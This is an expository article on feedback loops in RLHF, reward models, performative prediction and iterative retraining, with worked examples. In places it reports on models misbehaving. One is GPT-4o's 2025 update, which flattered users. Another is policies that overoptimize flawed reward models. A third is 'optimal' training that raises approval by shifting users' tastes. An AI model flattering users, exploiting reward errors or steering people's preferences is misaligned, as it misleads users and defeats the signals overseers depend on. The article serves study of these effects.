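# Feedback loops in RLHF, personalization and interactive assistants

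## How an assistant's use becomes its training data

Developers make an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini by taking a language model, which is a program that continues text, and training it further to answer requests. Some of this further training uses data that depends on the assistant's own answers. People compare its answers and mark the one they prefer. Users click a thumbs-up, or give up and ask again. Developers keep some answers as examples for the next version. That version answers differently, so people judge different answers and the data changes again. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the system's output returns as its input.

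An assistant affects the records it will later learn from. Textbook machine learning mostly assumes that this doesn't happen, as is the case for a model that learns to predict rainfall. The loop gives developers fresh judgements on their model's current behaviour, but it can also carry the model's faults into its successor.

### From raw text to an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model. If someone types "Why does my bread come out dense?", a base model might answer, but it might just as well produce more baking questions, because on web pages one question often follows another.

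Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers, using the same next-token method. For the bread question, the example answer might explain that the dough probably needed a longer rise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company updates ChatGPT, mentions "ideal responses written by humans or existing models" at this stage. So text from the model itself or a predecessor can enter training this early.

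Imitation requires someone to write a good answer first, and it gives no information about which of two decent answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of answers instead. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer. RLHF relies on the fact that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which Lambert points out in the book's chapter *Preference Data*.

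### One prompt through RLHF

RLHF usually starts from the model that SFT produced. This model is called the *policy* when it is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, and developers sample two. Answer A to the bread question gives one cause, a short rise, and describes a test for it, which is to press the dough and see how fast the dent fills. Answer B lists eight possible causes, from old yeast to a cool oven, without indicating which is most likely.

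When a rater picks answer A over answer B, the prompt, the two answers and the choice together make one item of *preference data*. In some interfaces, raters also mark how strong their preference is on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The choice is only relative, so A may be wrong and still beat B. Lambert notes that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both answers are incorrect.

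Training needs scores for a great many answers that no person will ever judge. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. What ties these numbers to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, the basis of what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the most common kind of reward model:

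P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. If the reward model gives A 1.4 and B 0.4, the difference is 1, and the formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 73%. A difference of 2 would make it 88%, and equal rewards make it 50%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward of 1.4 means little by itself.

Developers fit the reward model by raising the probability it assigns to the choices raters made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability. Our rater chose A, to which the model had assigned a probability of 73%, so the loss is 0.31 and the correction to the two scores is small. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31 and the correction nearly three times as large. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model predicts raters' choices fairly well,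 at least for answers similar to the ones they compared.

Next comes the policy update. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. With nothing else in place, this would push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including whatever it scores highly by mistake. So the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the SFT model from which training set out:

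objective = expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Manning's *Training Overview* calls this second term a "distance-based regularizer". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets how strongly the term penalizes moving away from the old policy.

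For simplicity, suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β is 0.5.

| Chance of giving answer A | Expected reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 88% | 1.28 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 100% | 1.40 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

Always giving answer A earns the most reward, but giving it 88% of the time is best once the penalty is included. In general, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example, this raises the odds of A against B from 1 to about 7.4. With β at 0.2, the odds would rise to about 148, and the policy would almost never give answer B.

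OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the trained model behaves.

### Why the judgements go out of date

The update changes which answers people will see. Perhaps the new policy often gives a longer version of answer A, with a rising schedule attached. The old policy hardly ever did this, so no rater has compared two such answers, and the reward model scores them by extrapolation. The remedy is *iterative RLHF*, which repeats the cycle by sampling answers from the new policy, collecting new judgements, retraining the reward model and updating the policy again.

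In reinforcement learning, data is *on-policy* if it was generated by the most recent version of the model being trained, and *off-policy* if it came from any other version. Lambert explains that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. In both cases, people want on-policy data because models differ in how they phrase and lay out their answers, so a comparison between two answers from another company's model may depend on a difference that never appears in the current model's answers.

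It is hard to say how much this matters. Lambert calls on-policy data "particularly important for effective RLHF training" and cites a study of reward models in support, but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". Some of the public evidence is indirect. Technical reports on early versions of Claude and on Meta's Llama 2 describe several rounds of RLHF and credit them with better final performance. But a developer that runs more rounds also collects more data, so those reports cannot show how much of the improvement came from fresh judgements and how much from additional ones.

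The problem mostly doesn't affect SFT examples. The model learns by imitating them, not by comparing two of its own answers, so a good answer that a person wrote two years ago can still be used for training.

### Four ways back

A deployed model's behaviour returns to its developers, or to its own later conversations, by four main routes.

| Route | Who supplies the signal | How fast it returns | Do the weights change? |
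|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison of answers | Contracted raters | Weeks | Yes, at the next training round |
| Ratings and actions in live use | Users | Usually days to months | Only if the developer trains on them |
| Memories and profiles | The user, through past conversations | By the next conversation | No |
| Outputs reused as examples | An earlier model, plus whoever or whatever selects its answers | By the next training run | Yes |

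**Paid raters** are the slow and expensive source of training data. Lambert describes a six-week contract of about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches. The first batches are mostly for calibration, and the team can expect to discard much of them. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. Meta went through 14 stages of this kind for Llama 2. Delays are a constant problem because data companies schedule their workers weeks or months ahead while the model keeps changing. If training goes badly, the team may spend the last weeks of its contract paying for ratings of answers from a model it no longer trusts.

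In multi-turn conversations, the feedback loop also operates during data collection. When raters judge every turn, the conversation usually continues from the answer they chose, so each choice helps determine the next prompt.

**Live use** gives developers far more material. Assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and sometimes two answers side by side. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures per request and fine-tunes its models on users' picks. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it does not directly fit the Bradley–Terry formula, which models comparisons between two answers. Developers can use a training method designed for ratings of single answers, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or they can turn the clicks into an additional reward. OpenAI added such a reward in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered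 users.

Users' reactions can shape the next assistant even if no one trains on them. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and their patterns of use. These results don't change the model's weights, but they help OpenAI decide which model to release to everyone else, and that model then generates the answers in the next round of data. Months can pass between a user's click and the next big update, though the coding tool Cursor has cut the whole cycle to hours.

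Live use is an attractive source of training data because assistants have so many users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports that Gemini passed 1 billion monthly users in August. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users rated one answer each week, the company would collect 1.2 million ratings a week at almost no cost.

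These ratings also come from people with a stake in the answer. Someone who asks for baking advice and then bakes the loaf finds out whether the advice was right, whereas a paid rater judges only how it reads. Users' questions also change over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people are using the product more often and for a broader range of tasks, so a set of prompts bought a year ago will miss some of what they now ask. The ratings are still noisy, however. Lambert reproduces a pair of ChatGPT answers so close in content that a developer would learn very little from a click on either, and the users who click may not resemble those who don't.

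**Reused outputs** can become training data without anyone reading them. A developer can sample many answers to the bread question, keep the one the reward model scores highest and add it to the SFT examples for the next model. Developers can also make preference data from a model's outputs. In an example from Lambert, a model writes two poems about a goldfish, one with the instruction to begin every sentence with the letter g and one without. The developer then stores both poems under the prompt that contains the instruction and marks the first as preferred, without anyone comparing them. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

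Developers also use other models to judge responses, a practice known as AI feedback, and the balance between human and AI preferences behind the latest assistants is not public. As of 2026, no open model's developers have released both its complete human preference data and an account of how they collected it. Outsiders can therefore describe these routes but cannot measure how much each contributes to a leading assistant.

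**Memory** differs from the rest because it changes the policy's input and leaves its weights the same. Suppose the assistant stores a note that a user bakes with rye flour and likes short answers. When the user returns, the software places the note in front of the new prompt, and the answer changes. Another user who asks about dense bread gets the same answer they would have got without the note. If the first user deletes the note, its direct effect on later conversations ends, whereas a preference learned in training can't be deleted this way because it is spread across billions of weights.

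Memory is one form of *personalization*, the adaptation of answers to one user or group. Developers can also personalize by training separate weights for a user or group. Memory creates its own small loop, because an answer fitted to a stored note influences what the user says next, and the assistant may store a new note from that conversation. This loop can also join the training loop. If the user gives the short rye-flour answer a thumbs-up and the developer trains on that click, a preference first stored for one person starts to affect the answers everyone receives.

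## What it means for data to depend on the model

If a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant will default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's later records then reflect its model as well as its customers. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a mathematical account of models that change their own data. The account also applies to AI assistants, although some of its assumptions fit them badly.

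Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The textbook approach is to find the θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed source of data, D, where the loss measures how badly the model does on one example. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that people would observe after deploying the model with parameters θ. For an assistant, one item of data might be a prompt, the model's answer and the user's reaction. A different model might have attracted different prompts, would have given different answers, and might have left its users with different tastes.

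The next step is to measure each model on the data that it brings about:

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

The model appears twice on the right-hand side. Changing it alters how well it does with a given audience, and also alters the audience.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the idealized version, they deploy a model, collect data from D(θ), find the model with the lowest loss on that data, deploy it and repeat. A *stable point* is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged. An *optimal point* is a model with the lowest performative risk, and it need not be stable.

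A developer can check for stability by looking for another model that does better on the data at hand. Checking for optimality is much harder, because the developer would need to know how every other model would do on the data that model itself would produce. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers. The data that a stable model produces contain no evidence against it, but a better model may still exist.

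Economists encountered this problem much earlier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a widely read economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that at least one possible forecast would still come true if published, provided the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps.

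### An illustration: how warm should an assistant be?

The following example is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose a developer can adjust only one property of an assistant, its warmth θ. Users' average taste for warmth is 1 + εθ, so each unit of warmth they experience raises their taste by ε. Their approval is

approval = taste × θ − θ²/2

For any given taste, approval is highest when warmth equals taste. Retraining therefore sets θ to the current average taste.

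If the assistant starts cold (θ = 0) and ε is 0.25, users' taste is 1, so the first retraining sets warmth to 1. Users of this warmer assistant have a taste of 1.25, so the second retraining sets warmth to 1.25, and the third sets it to 1.31. Warmth settles at 1.33, where it equals taste.

A developer who knew the map could get more approval than at the stable point. Substituting the formula for taste into the formula for approval gives θ − (½ − ε)θ², which is highest at θ = 2. Approval there is 1.00, compared with 0.89 at the stable point. But taste at θ = 2 is only 1.5, so the assistant is warmer than its users want, even after it has made them want more warmth. If the developer retrained from there, warmth would fall to 1.5, then to 1.38, and keep falling towards 1.33.

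Stronger feedback changes the picture:

| ε | Warmth after each retraining, starting from 0 | Where retraining settles | Where approval is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.31, … | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1, 1.6, 1.96, … | 2.5 | No maximum |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, … | Never | No maximum |

At ε = 0.6, retraining looks well behaved, yet approval keeps rising as the assistant gets warmer. Perdomo and colleagues use the same algebra in an example about predicting a biased coin, where the stable point is proportional to 1/(1 − ε) and the optimal point to 1/(1 − 2ε).

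### "Optimal" includes changing the users

The extra approval at θ = 2 comes from the change in taste. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any change in performative risk into *learning*, which is doing better on the data as they currently stand, and *steering*, which is shifting the data in a more favourable direction. Suppose the developer raises warmth from 1.33 to 2 while taste stays at 1.33. Approval falls from 0.89 to 0.67, which is a loss from learning. Taste then rises to 1.5, and this steering adds 0.33, more than making up for the loss.

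The "optimal" assistant earns an approval of zero when judged by users' initial taste of 1, the same as a completely cold assistant, while the stable assistant earns 0.44. "Optimal" is therefore a technical term here, based on a formula that counts gains from changing people the same as gains from serving them. Some of these changes are welcome (a good tutor may leave pupils with a taste for harder problems), but the formula does not distinguish them from the rest. It also does not imply that a trained assistant will pursue such gains deliberately, which is an empirical question.

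Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) studied forecasters who minimize performative risk when predicting yes-or-no outcomes, in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. The forecaster's squared error has two components: the gap between the forecast and the true average, and the unpredictability of the outcome itself. Pushing the population towards all-yes or all-no reduces the second component. If higher forecasts make "yes" more likely, the best forecast is therefore biased and shifts the average towards an extreme. When changing the forecast moves the average outcome by at least half as much, the best forecast is at the edge of the allowed range, which corresponds to the missing maximum at ε = 0.6.

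A naive forecaster, which ignores its own influence, causes neither bias nor shift in the same positive-feedback case if it starts from equilibrium. With negative feedback the ranking reverses, and the naive forecaster has a larger bias and causes a larger shift than one that accounts for its influence. Accounting for the loop can therefore reduce or increase its side effects.

### When retraining settles

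The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which retraining reaches a single stable point from any start. It has these assumptions:

- The loss is *strongly convex* in the model. Plotted against θ, it is a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ, so it has one clear bottom.
- The loss is *smooth*. If the model or a data point changes a little, the slope of the bowl changes by at most β times as much.
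- The data shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the model. The measure of shift is the earth mover's distance, which is how far one would have to carry probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.
- ε is smaller than γ/β.

The proof starts from the assumption that moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, and because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most εβ/γ. When that ratio is below 1, each retraining moves the model less than the last. After k rounds, the remaining distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the original distance. In the warmth example, β and γ are both 1, so each round multiplies the distance by exactly ε, and retraining diverges when ε is above 1.

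Perdomo and colleagues show that dropping any one of these conditions can break the result. In one of their counterexamples, the loss is linear in θ instead of bowl-shaped, and θ is limited to the range from −1 to 1. Retraining makes θ jump between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

The theorem describes the worst case, so a particular system may do better. In a simulation based on the records of 18,357 borrowers, applicants adjusted three of ten features to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and oscillated when ε was large. A procedure that takes one small training step per round also converged for small ε, even though the theorem for that procedure covers none of the values tested.

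A second theorem shows that stable and optimal points lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. The two are therefore close when the feedback is weak, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. The theorem doesn't rule this out in the warmth example, because L grows with the assistant's warmth and there is no bound unless warmth is capped.

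### How this differs from similar problems

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Some of the broadening in what people ask of ChatGPT, for instance, might have happened with any assistant. Data depend on the model only if a different model would have led to different data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data as a mixture in which a share α drifts by itself and the rest responds to the model. If half the data drift by themselves, retraining can tolerate an ε twice as large. But the drift also moves the stable point, and if that point moves erratically, a model trained on last month's data will keep missing it.

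*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Concept shift* is a change in that relation. Neither term specifies a cause, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a deployed model can cause either. If a new policy writes longer answers, raters see different pairs, but they may judge any given pair as they always did. If users come to like warmth because their assistant is warm, they judge the same pair differently. Paid comparison mostly makes data depend on the model through covariate shift, while live use can produce both kinds of shift.

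In *active learning*, the model helps choose which examples people label. A developer might send raters only the pairs the reward model is least certain about. The training set then depends on the model. But a rater would judge a given pair the same way whichever model picked it, and the developer still wants good results on a fixed population.

Reinforcement learning is a closer comparison. A chess program learns from positions that its own moves lead to, so its data depend on its policy, but the rules of chess stay the same whatever it plays. The policy update in RLHF works the same way while the reward model is frozen, because the policy keeps producing new answers and a fixed function scores them.

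Perdomo and colleagues concede that any performative problem can be rewritten as reinforcement learning. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the "action" is then the release of a whole model. But a reinforcement learner in the simplest setting sees only a score, while a developer who releases a model sees all the data that follow and can use them to estimate how other models would have done on the same data.

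Kehrenberg and colleagues also warn against equating the idea with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart's law usually involves someone gaming the measure. When drivers follow a navigation app onto a quiet road and jam it, they make the app's prediction false without gaming anything.

### Two borderline cases

Suppose a developer buys comparisons of an older model's answers and trains a new model on them once. The new model cannot change these data, so D(θ) is the same for every θ, ε is zero, and the stable and optimal points are both the ordinary supervised solution. The new model may well inherit the old one's faults, but there is no feedback loop unless the developer collects its next dataset from the new model. A fixed dataset also leaves out anything the new model does to its users after release, so a developer can have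 a static training problem and a performative deployment at the same time.

In the other case, company B trains its model on the outputs of company A's assistant. For B, this is outside data that may drift whenever A updates its model. Neither company has a feedback loop as long as B's model doesn't affect A's data. But B's users may post its answers on the web, where A collects training text, or they may get used to B's style and judge A's answers by it when they rate them. A's data then depend on its own earlier model through B's model. If A looks only at its own records, it will probably attribute the change in its data to outside drift.

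The theory extends to this situation, in which each learner's data depend on every learner's model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, define a stable point for the group as one where no learner could have done better with another model on the data that everyone's models jointly produced. Competition may also weaken each company's influence. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, two firms with interchangeable services have no power to steer users, because users lose nothing by leaving. Assistants that remember their users are less interchangeable than those services.

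### Where language models fit badly

The bowl-shaped loss is the most obvious mismatch with neural networks, whose loss has many low points because quite different sets of weights can produce identical answers. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to how differently users will react. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) defines the distribution map on a model's predictions instead of its weights, so it doesn't require the loss to be convex in the weights. *SPRINT* (2025) proves convergence for non-convex losses, but only to the neighbourhood of a point where small training steps stop helping.

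People's reactions can also change abruptly. If users all demand shorter answers once length passes some limit, and longer ones below it, a developer who retrains on only the latest data will alternate between answers that are too long and too short, and no stable model exists. Even when the data respond gradually, a stable model may be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that just beyond the theorem's threshold, finding one becomes as hard in general as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game.

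Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the developer keep many versions and serve one at random. If the training method does nearly as well over the rounds as the best single model chosen in hindsight, this mixture is approximately stable, whatever the distribution map. In a numerical version of the answer-length problem, retraining on *all* past data also brings the versions ever closer to the threshold, which happens to be optimal. The stability result still relies on training methods whose guarantees mostly require convex losses, and a stable mixture can be as much of an echo chamber as a stable model.

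The distribution map also does not account for history, so a given model produces the same data whether people meet it first or after ten others. Real users carry habits from one model to the next. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models preferences that drift a little further towards the model's output in each round. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. Applied to warmth, its example sets the next taste to 1 + ε × current taste + ε × warmth. Retraining then multiplies each change by 2ε instead of ε, so it converges only below ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.6, warmth increases without limit, whereas the memoryless version settled at 2.5.

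Brown and colleagues also analyse a strategy in which the developer waits for users to adjust to each model before retraining. This needs fewer retrainings in some settings, but users spend longer with each model.

Finally, developers don't know the map. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that if the feedback is simple enough, they can estimate its strength from successive versions of the model. In the warmth example, the first retraining changed θ by 1 and the second by 0.25. The ratio gives ε = 0.25, so the developer can set θ to 1.33 without further rounds. This method fails if tastes are also changing for other reasons, because the ratio then reflects both causes.

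Hardt's broader result is more encouraging about strong feedback. Suppose people respond partly to the model's own influence and partly to a *stable signal*, such as real quality, that doesn't depend on the model. A penalty on large values then makes retraining converge even where it would otherwise diverge. Retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size, which is enough to rank the alternatives correctly. For example, if clicks are 90% due to prominent display on a platform and 10% due to quality, retraining with a suitable penalty still ends up ranking by quality.

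This conclusion holds only if feedback is equally strong for every quality, and Hardt notes that the ranking can change if it isn't. Suppose users' original taste is 2 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, with an ε of 0.1 for accuracy and 0.6 for warmth. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 2.2 for accuracy and 2.5 for warmth, so warmth ends up ranked above accuracy.

The penalty's effect also depends on what it pulls towards, which in RLHF is the reference policy. For example, with ε = 1.2 for warmth and a penalty of half the squared distance from a reference, retraining settles at a warmth of 1.25 if the reference stays at zero. If the developer instead resets the reference to the latest model in every round, warmth still grows without limit, but more slowly, with each change 10% larger than the last rather than 20% larger, as it would be without the penalty. The analysis so far describes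 a single learner, whereas RLHF has two, the policy and the reward model.

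## Retraining the reward model on the assistant's own answers

In RLHF, developers use a reward model to train the policy, and they can then use the policy's answers to retrain the reward model. Developers who train the reward model only once skip the second step, while iterative RLHF deliberately repeats both.

### Why an old reward model stops working

A reward model predicts people's choices well for answers like those it was trained on, but it can fail on others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admits to not knowing and suggests Google. The other explains fluently that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them (the real figures are 538 and 270). The reward models scored the false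 explanation much higher. The researchers had written it by hand, while the reward models had been trained only on model-written answers.

The policy update also produces answers unlike most of those the reward model was trained on, because it favours answers with higher scores. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. They suggest that this happens because good answers are harder to tell apart, are rare in the data, and tend to have similar scores. Collecting new ratings of a better policy's answers fixes only the shortage of examples, so the benefit will probably shrink with each round.

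This is why they tried an early version of iterative RLHF. For about five weeks, they updated the deployed models roughly weekly and collected comparisons of the new answers, adding 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 they already had for helpfulness. They caution that their raters probably also improved during the project, which makes it harder to estimate how much the new answers contributed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the reward model gets no new ratings. Nobody can compute the true quality of an answer, so they used a fixed *gold reward model* in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its labels and optimized policies against those models. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is *overoptimization*, which means pushing the learned reward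 up after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

Their formula for the gold score under reinforcement learning uses d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the sizes of the reward model and its dataset. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, falls to 0.8 at 100, and returns to zero at 148. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model.

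A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given distance. Its effect was closer to stopping training early than to correcting the reward model.

Developers could instead collect more comparisons of the old policy's answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that this yields diminishing returns. In its model, the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Doubling M therefore raises the KL divergence at which the gain levels off by only about 0.7. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

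But the theorem assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the rest, so finding a good answer doesn't help find a better one. Iterative RLHF relies on good answers leading to better ones. For example, if raters like answers that include a baking test, the next policy produces more such answers, and raters can then compare good tests with poor ones.

### How each round works

In each round, developers sample answers from the latest policy, collect comparisons, retrain the reward model (usually on earlier rounds' comparisons as well) and update the policy. The reward model is always trained on answers from an earlier policy than the one it scores. In round three, for example, it learns from the second policy's answers but scores the third policy's answers while that policy is still changing. Smaller policy updates reduce this gap, but it then takes more rounds to make the same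 progress.

Updating a language model takes a lot of compute, so developers collect a large batch of comparisons before each update. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) calls this batched version "iterative RLHF" to distinguish it from updating after every comparison. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the reward model receives lightweight updates during policy training, using feedback from the policy.

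Sampling from the latest policy also limits what it can learn from raters. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that the standard method relies on the policy's randomness to produce alternatives. If the policy almost never suggests a longer rise, raters have little chance to show that they like the suggestion. The problem gets worse if training makes the policy's answers less varied.

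### Four rounds with a known standard

When developers repeat the loop, overoptimization could disappear or merely come later, or each new reward model could bring new errors for the policy to exploit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) investigate which of these happens. They describe their work as the first systematic study of the question.

They used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policy could move far enough for overoptimization to show. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds and tested the policies on 2,000 held-out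 instructions.

They compared several answers to each of three practical questions:

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model? | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Everything was clearly best |
| Which reward model scores the policy? | Latest; average or minimum of all so far; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
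| Where does the next policy start? | SFT policy; latest policy; a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point | SFT policy was the most reliable |

The first round showed ordinary overoptimization, with the gold score dropping below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, every way of pooling the data kept the gold score above zero even at high KL, provided the policy restarted from the SFT model. Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest scores, particularly at KL values between 50 and 200.

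In the public reports on Claude and Llama 2, later rounds had both fresher data and more of it, and this experiment helps separate the two effects. With the "latest round only" option, the fourth reward model learned from as many comparisons as the first, and the policy started from the same place. The only planned difference was that the comparisons came from a policy that had already been through RLHF. Scores still improved substantially, so fresh answers help even when the amount of data stays the same. Pooling all the rounds raised scores further, but this may be because it used four times the data, and Wolf and colleagues report no run that collected all 4,000 comparisons at the start.

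Restarting from the latest policy preserved earlier progress, along with any damage from earlier rounds. With sampled data, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Blending did better on average but could not fix the worst runs. A better reward model can't easily repair a policy that already gives bad answers, partly because prolonged training leaves little variety in the answers to select from.

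Larger reward models changed some of these results. With 160 million parameters, averaging the reward models or taking the lowest of their scores worked nearly as well as pooling all the data by the fourth round. But both methods require every past reward model to score every answer, whereas pooling makes each round of reward-model training longer than the last.

Improvement slowed after the third round for most methods, and all of them still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Part of this overoptimization was not visible in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, the two diverged again at high KL in every round. Errors among the highest-scoring answers barely affect the average, but training makes those answers more common.

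More rounds of retraining might not close the gap. Wolf and colleagues connect their loop to performative prediction by treating the reward model as the deployed model. Its data are the answers of the policy trained against it. The reward model is then stable if optimizing a policy against it and retraining on that policy's answers produces the same reward model. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence only if a small change in the model causes a small change in the data, and policy training can violate this condition. The optimal policy multiplies an answer's odds by the exponential of reward/β. With β at 0.0001, a change of 0.001 in the difference between two rewards would multiply the odds by about 22,000, though 6,000 training steps may not take a policy that far.

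The gold model also applies the same standard throughout, whereas a human rater's standard can shift with fatigue or with the answers already scored. These results therefore describe how well a reward model can learn a fixed standard. They come from models much smaller than any current assistant.

### The part of the gradient that standard training omits

Wolf and colleagues' loop treats each policy update as a separate problem with a fixed reward model, which leaves out how the policy's current answers determine what the next reward model learns. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes this effect by describing the loop as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader (the policy) moves first, knowing that a follower (the reward model) will respond.

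Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the usual objective of expected reward minus the KL penalty. Write φ*(θ) for the reward model that results from retraining on the answers of policy θ. After retraining, the policy's objective is

F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

A change in θ affects this objective in two ways, which the chain rule separates:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

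The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which gives the effect of changing the answers while the reward model stays the same. The second is the *parameter-steering* term, which gives the effect of the answers on the reward model. Different answers lead to different ratings, which change the reward model and therefore the scores it gives the policy's answers. Standard training uses only the first term.

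The factor dφ*/dθ follows from the fact that retraining ends where the slope of the reward model's loss, L, is zero. When the policy changes the data, the slope at the old φ* is no longer zero, so the reward model has to move until it is:

dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ × (∂²L/∂φ∂θ)

The last factor is how much the new answers change the slope of the loss. Dividing by the curvature converts this change into the distance the minimum moves. As in the proof of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, the minimum moves less when the loss is more sharply curved.

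Gauthier and colleagues then rewrite the steering term as a bonus or penalty for each answer:

effective reward = current reward + steering value

The steering value of an answer measures how the policy's average reward would change if that answer counted slightly more when the reward model was retrained. If the reward model overrates an answer that honest raters are about to mark down, giving that answer earns a high reward now but also produces the ratings that will lower its reward after retraining. The effective reward takes both effects into account.

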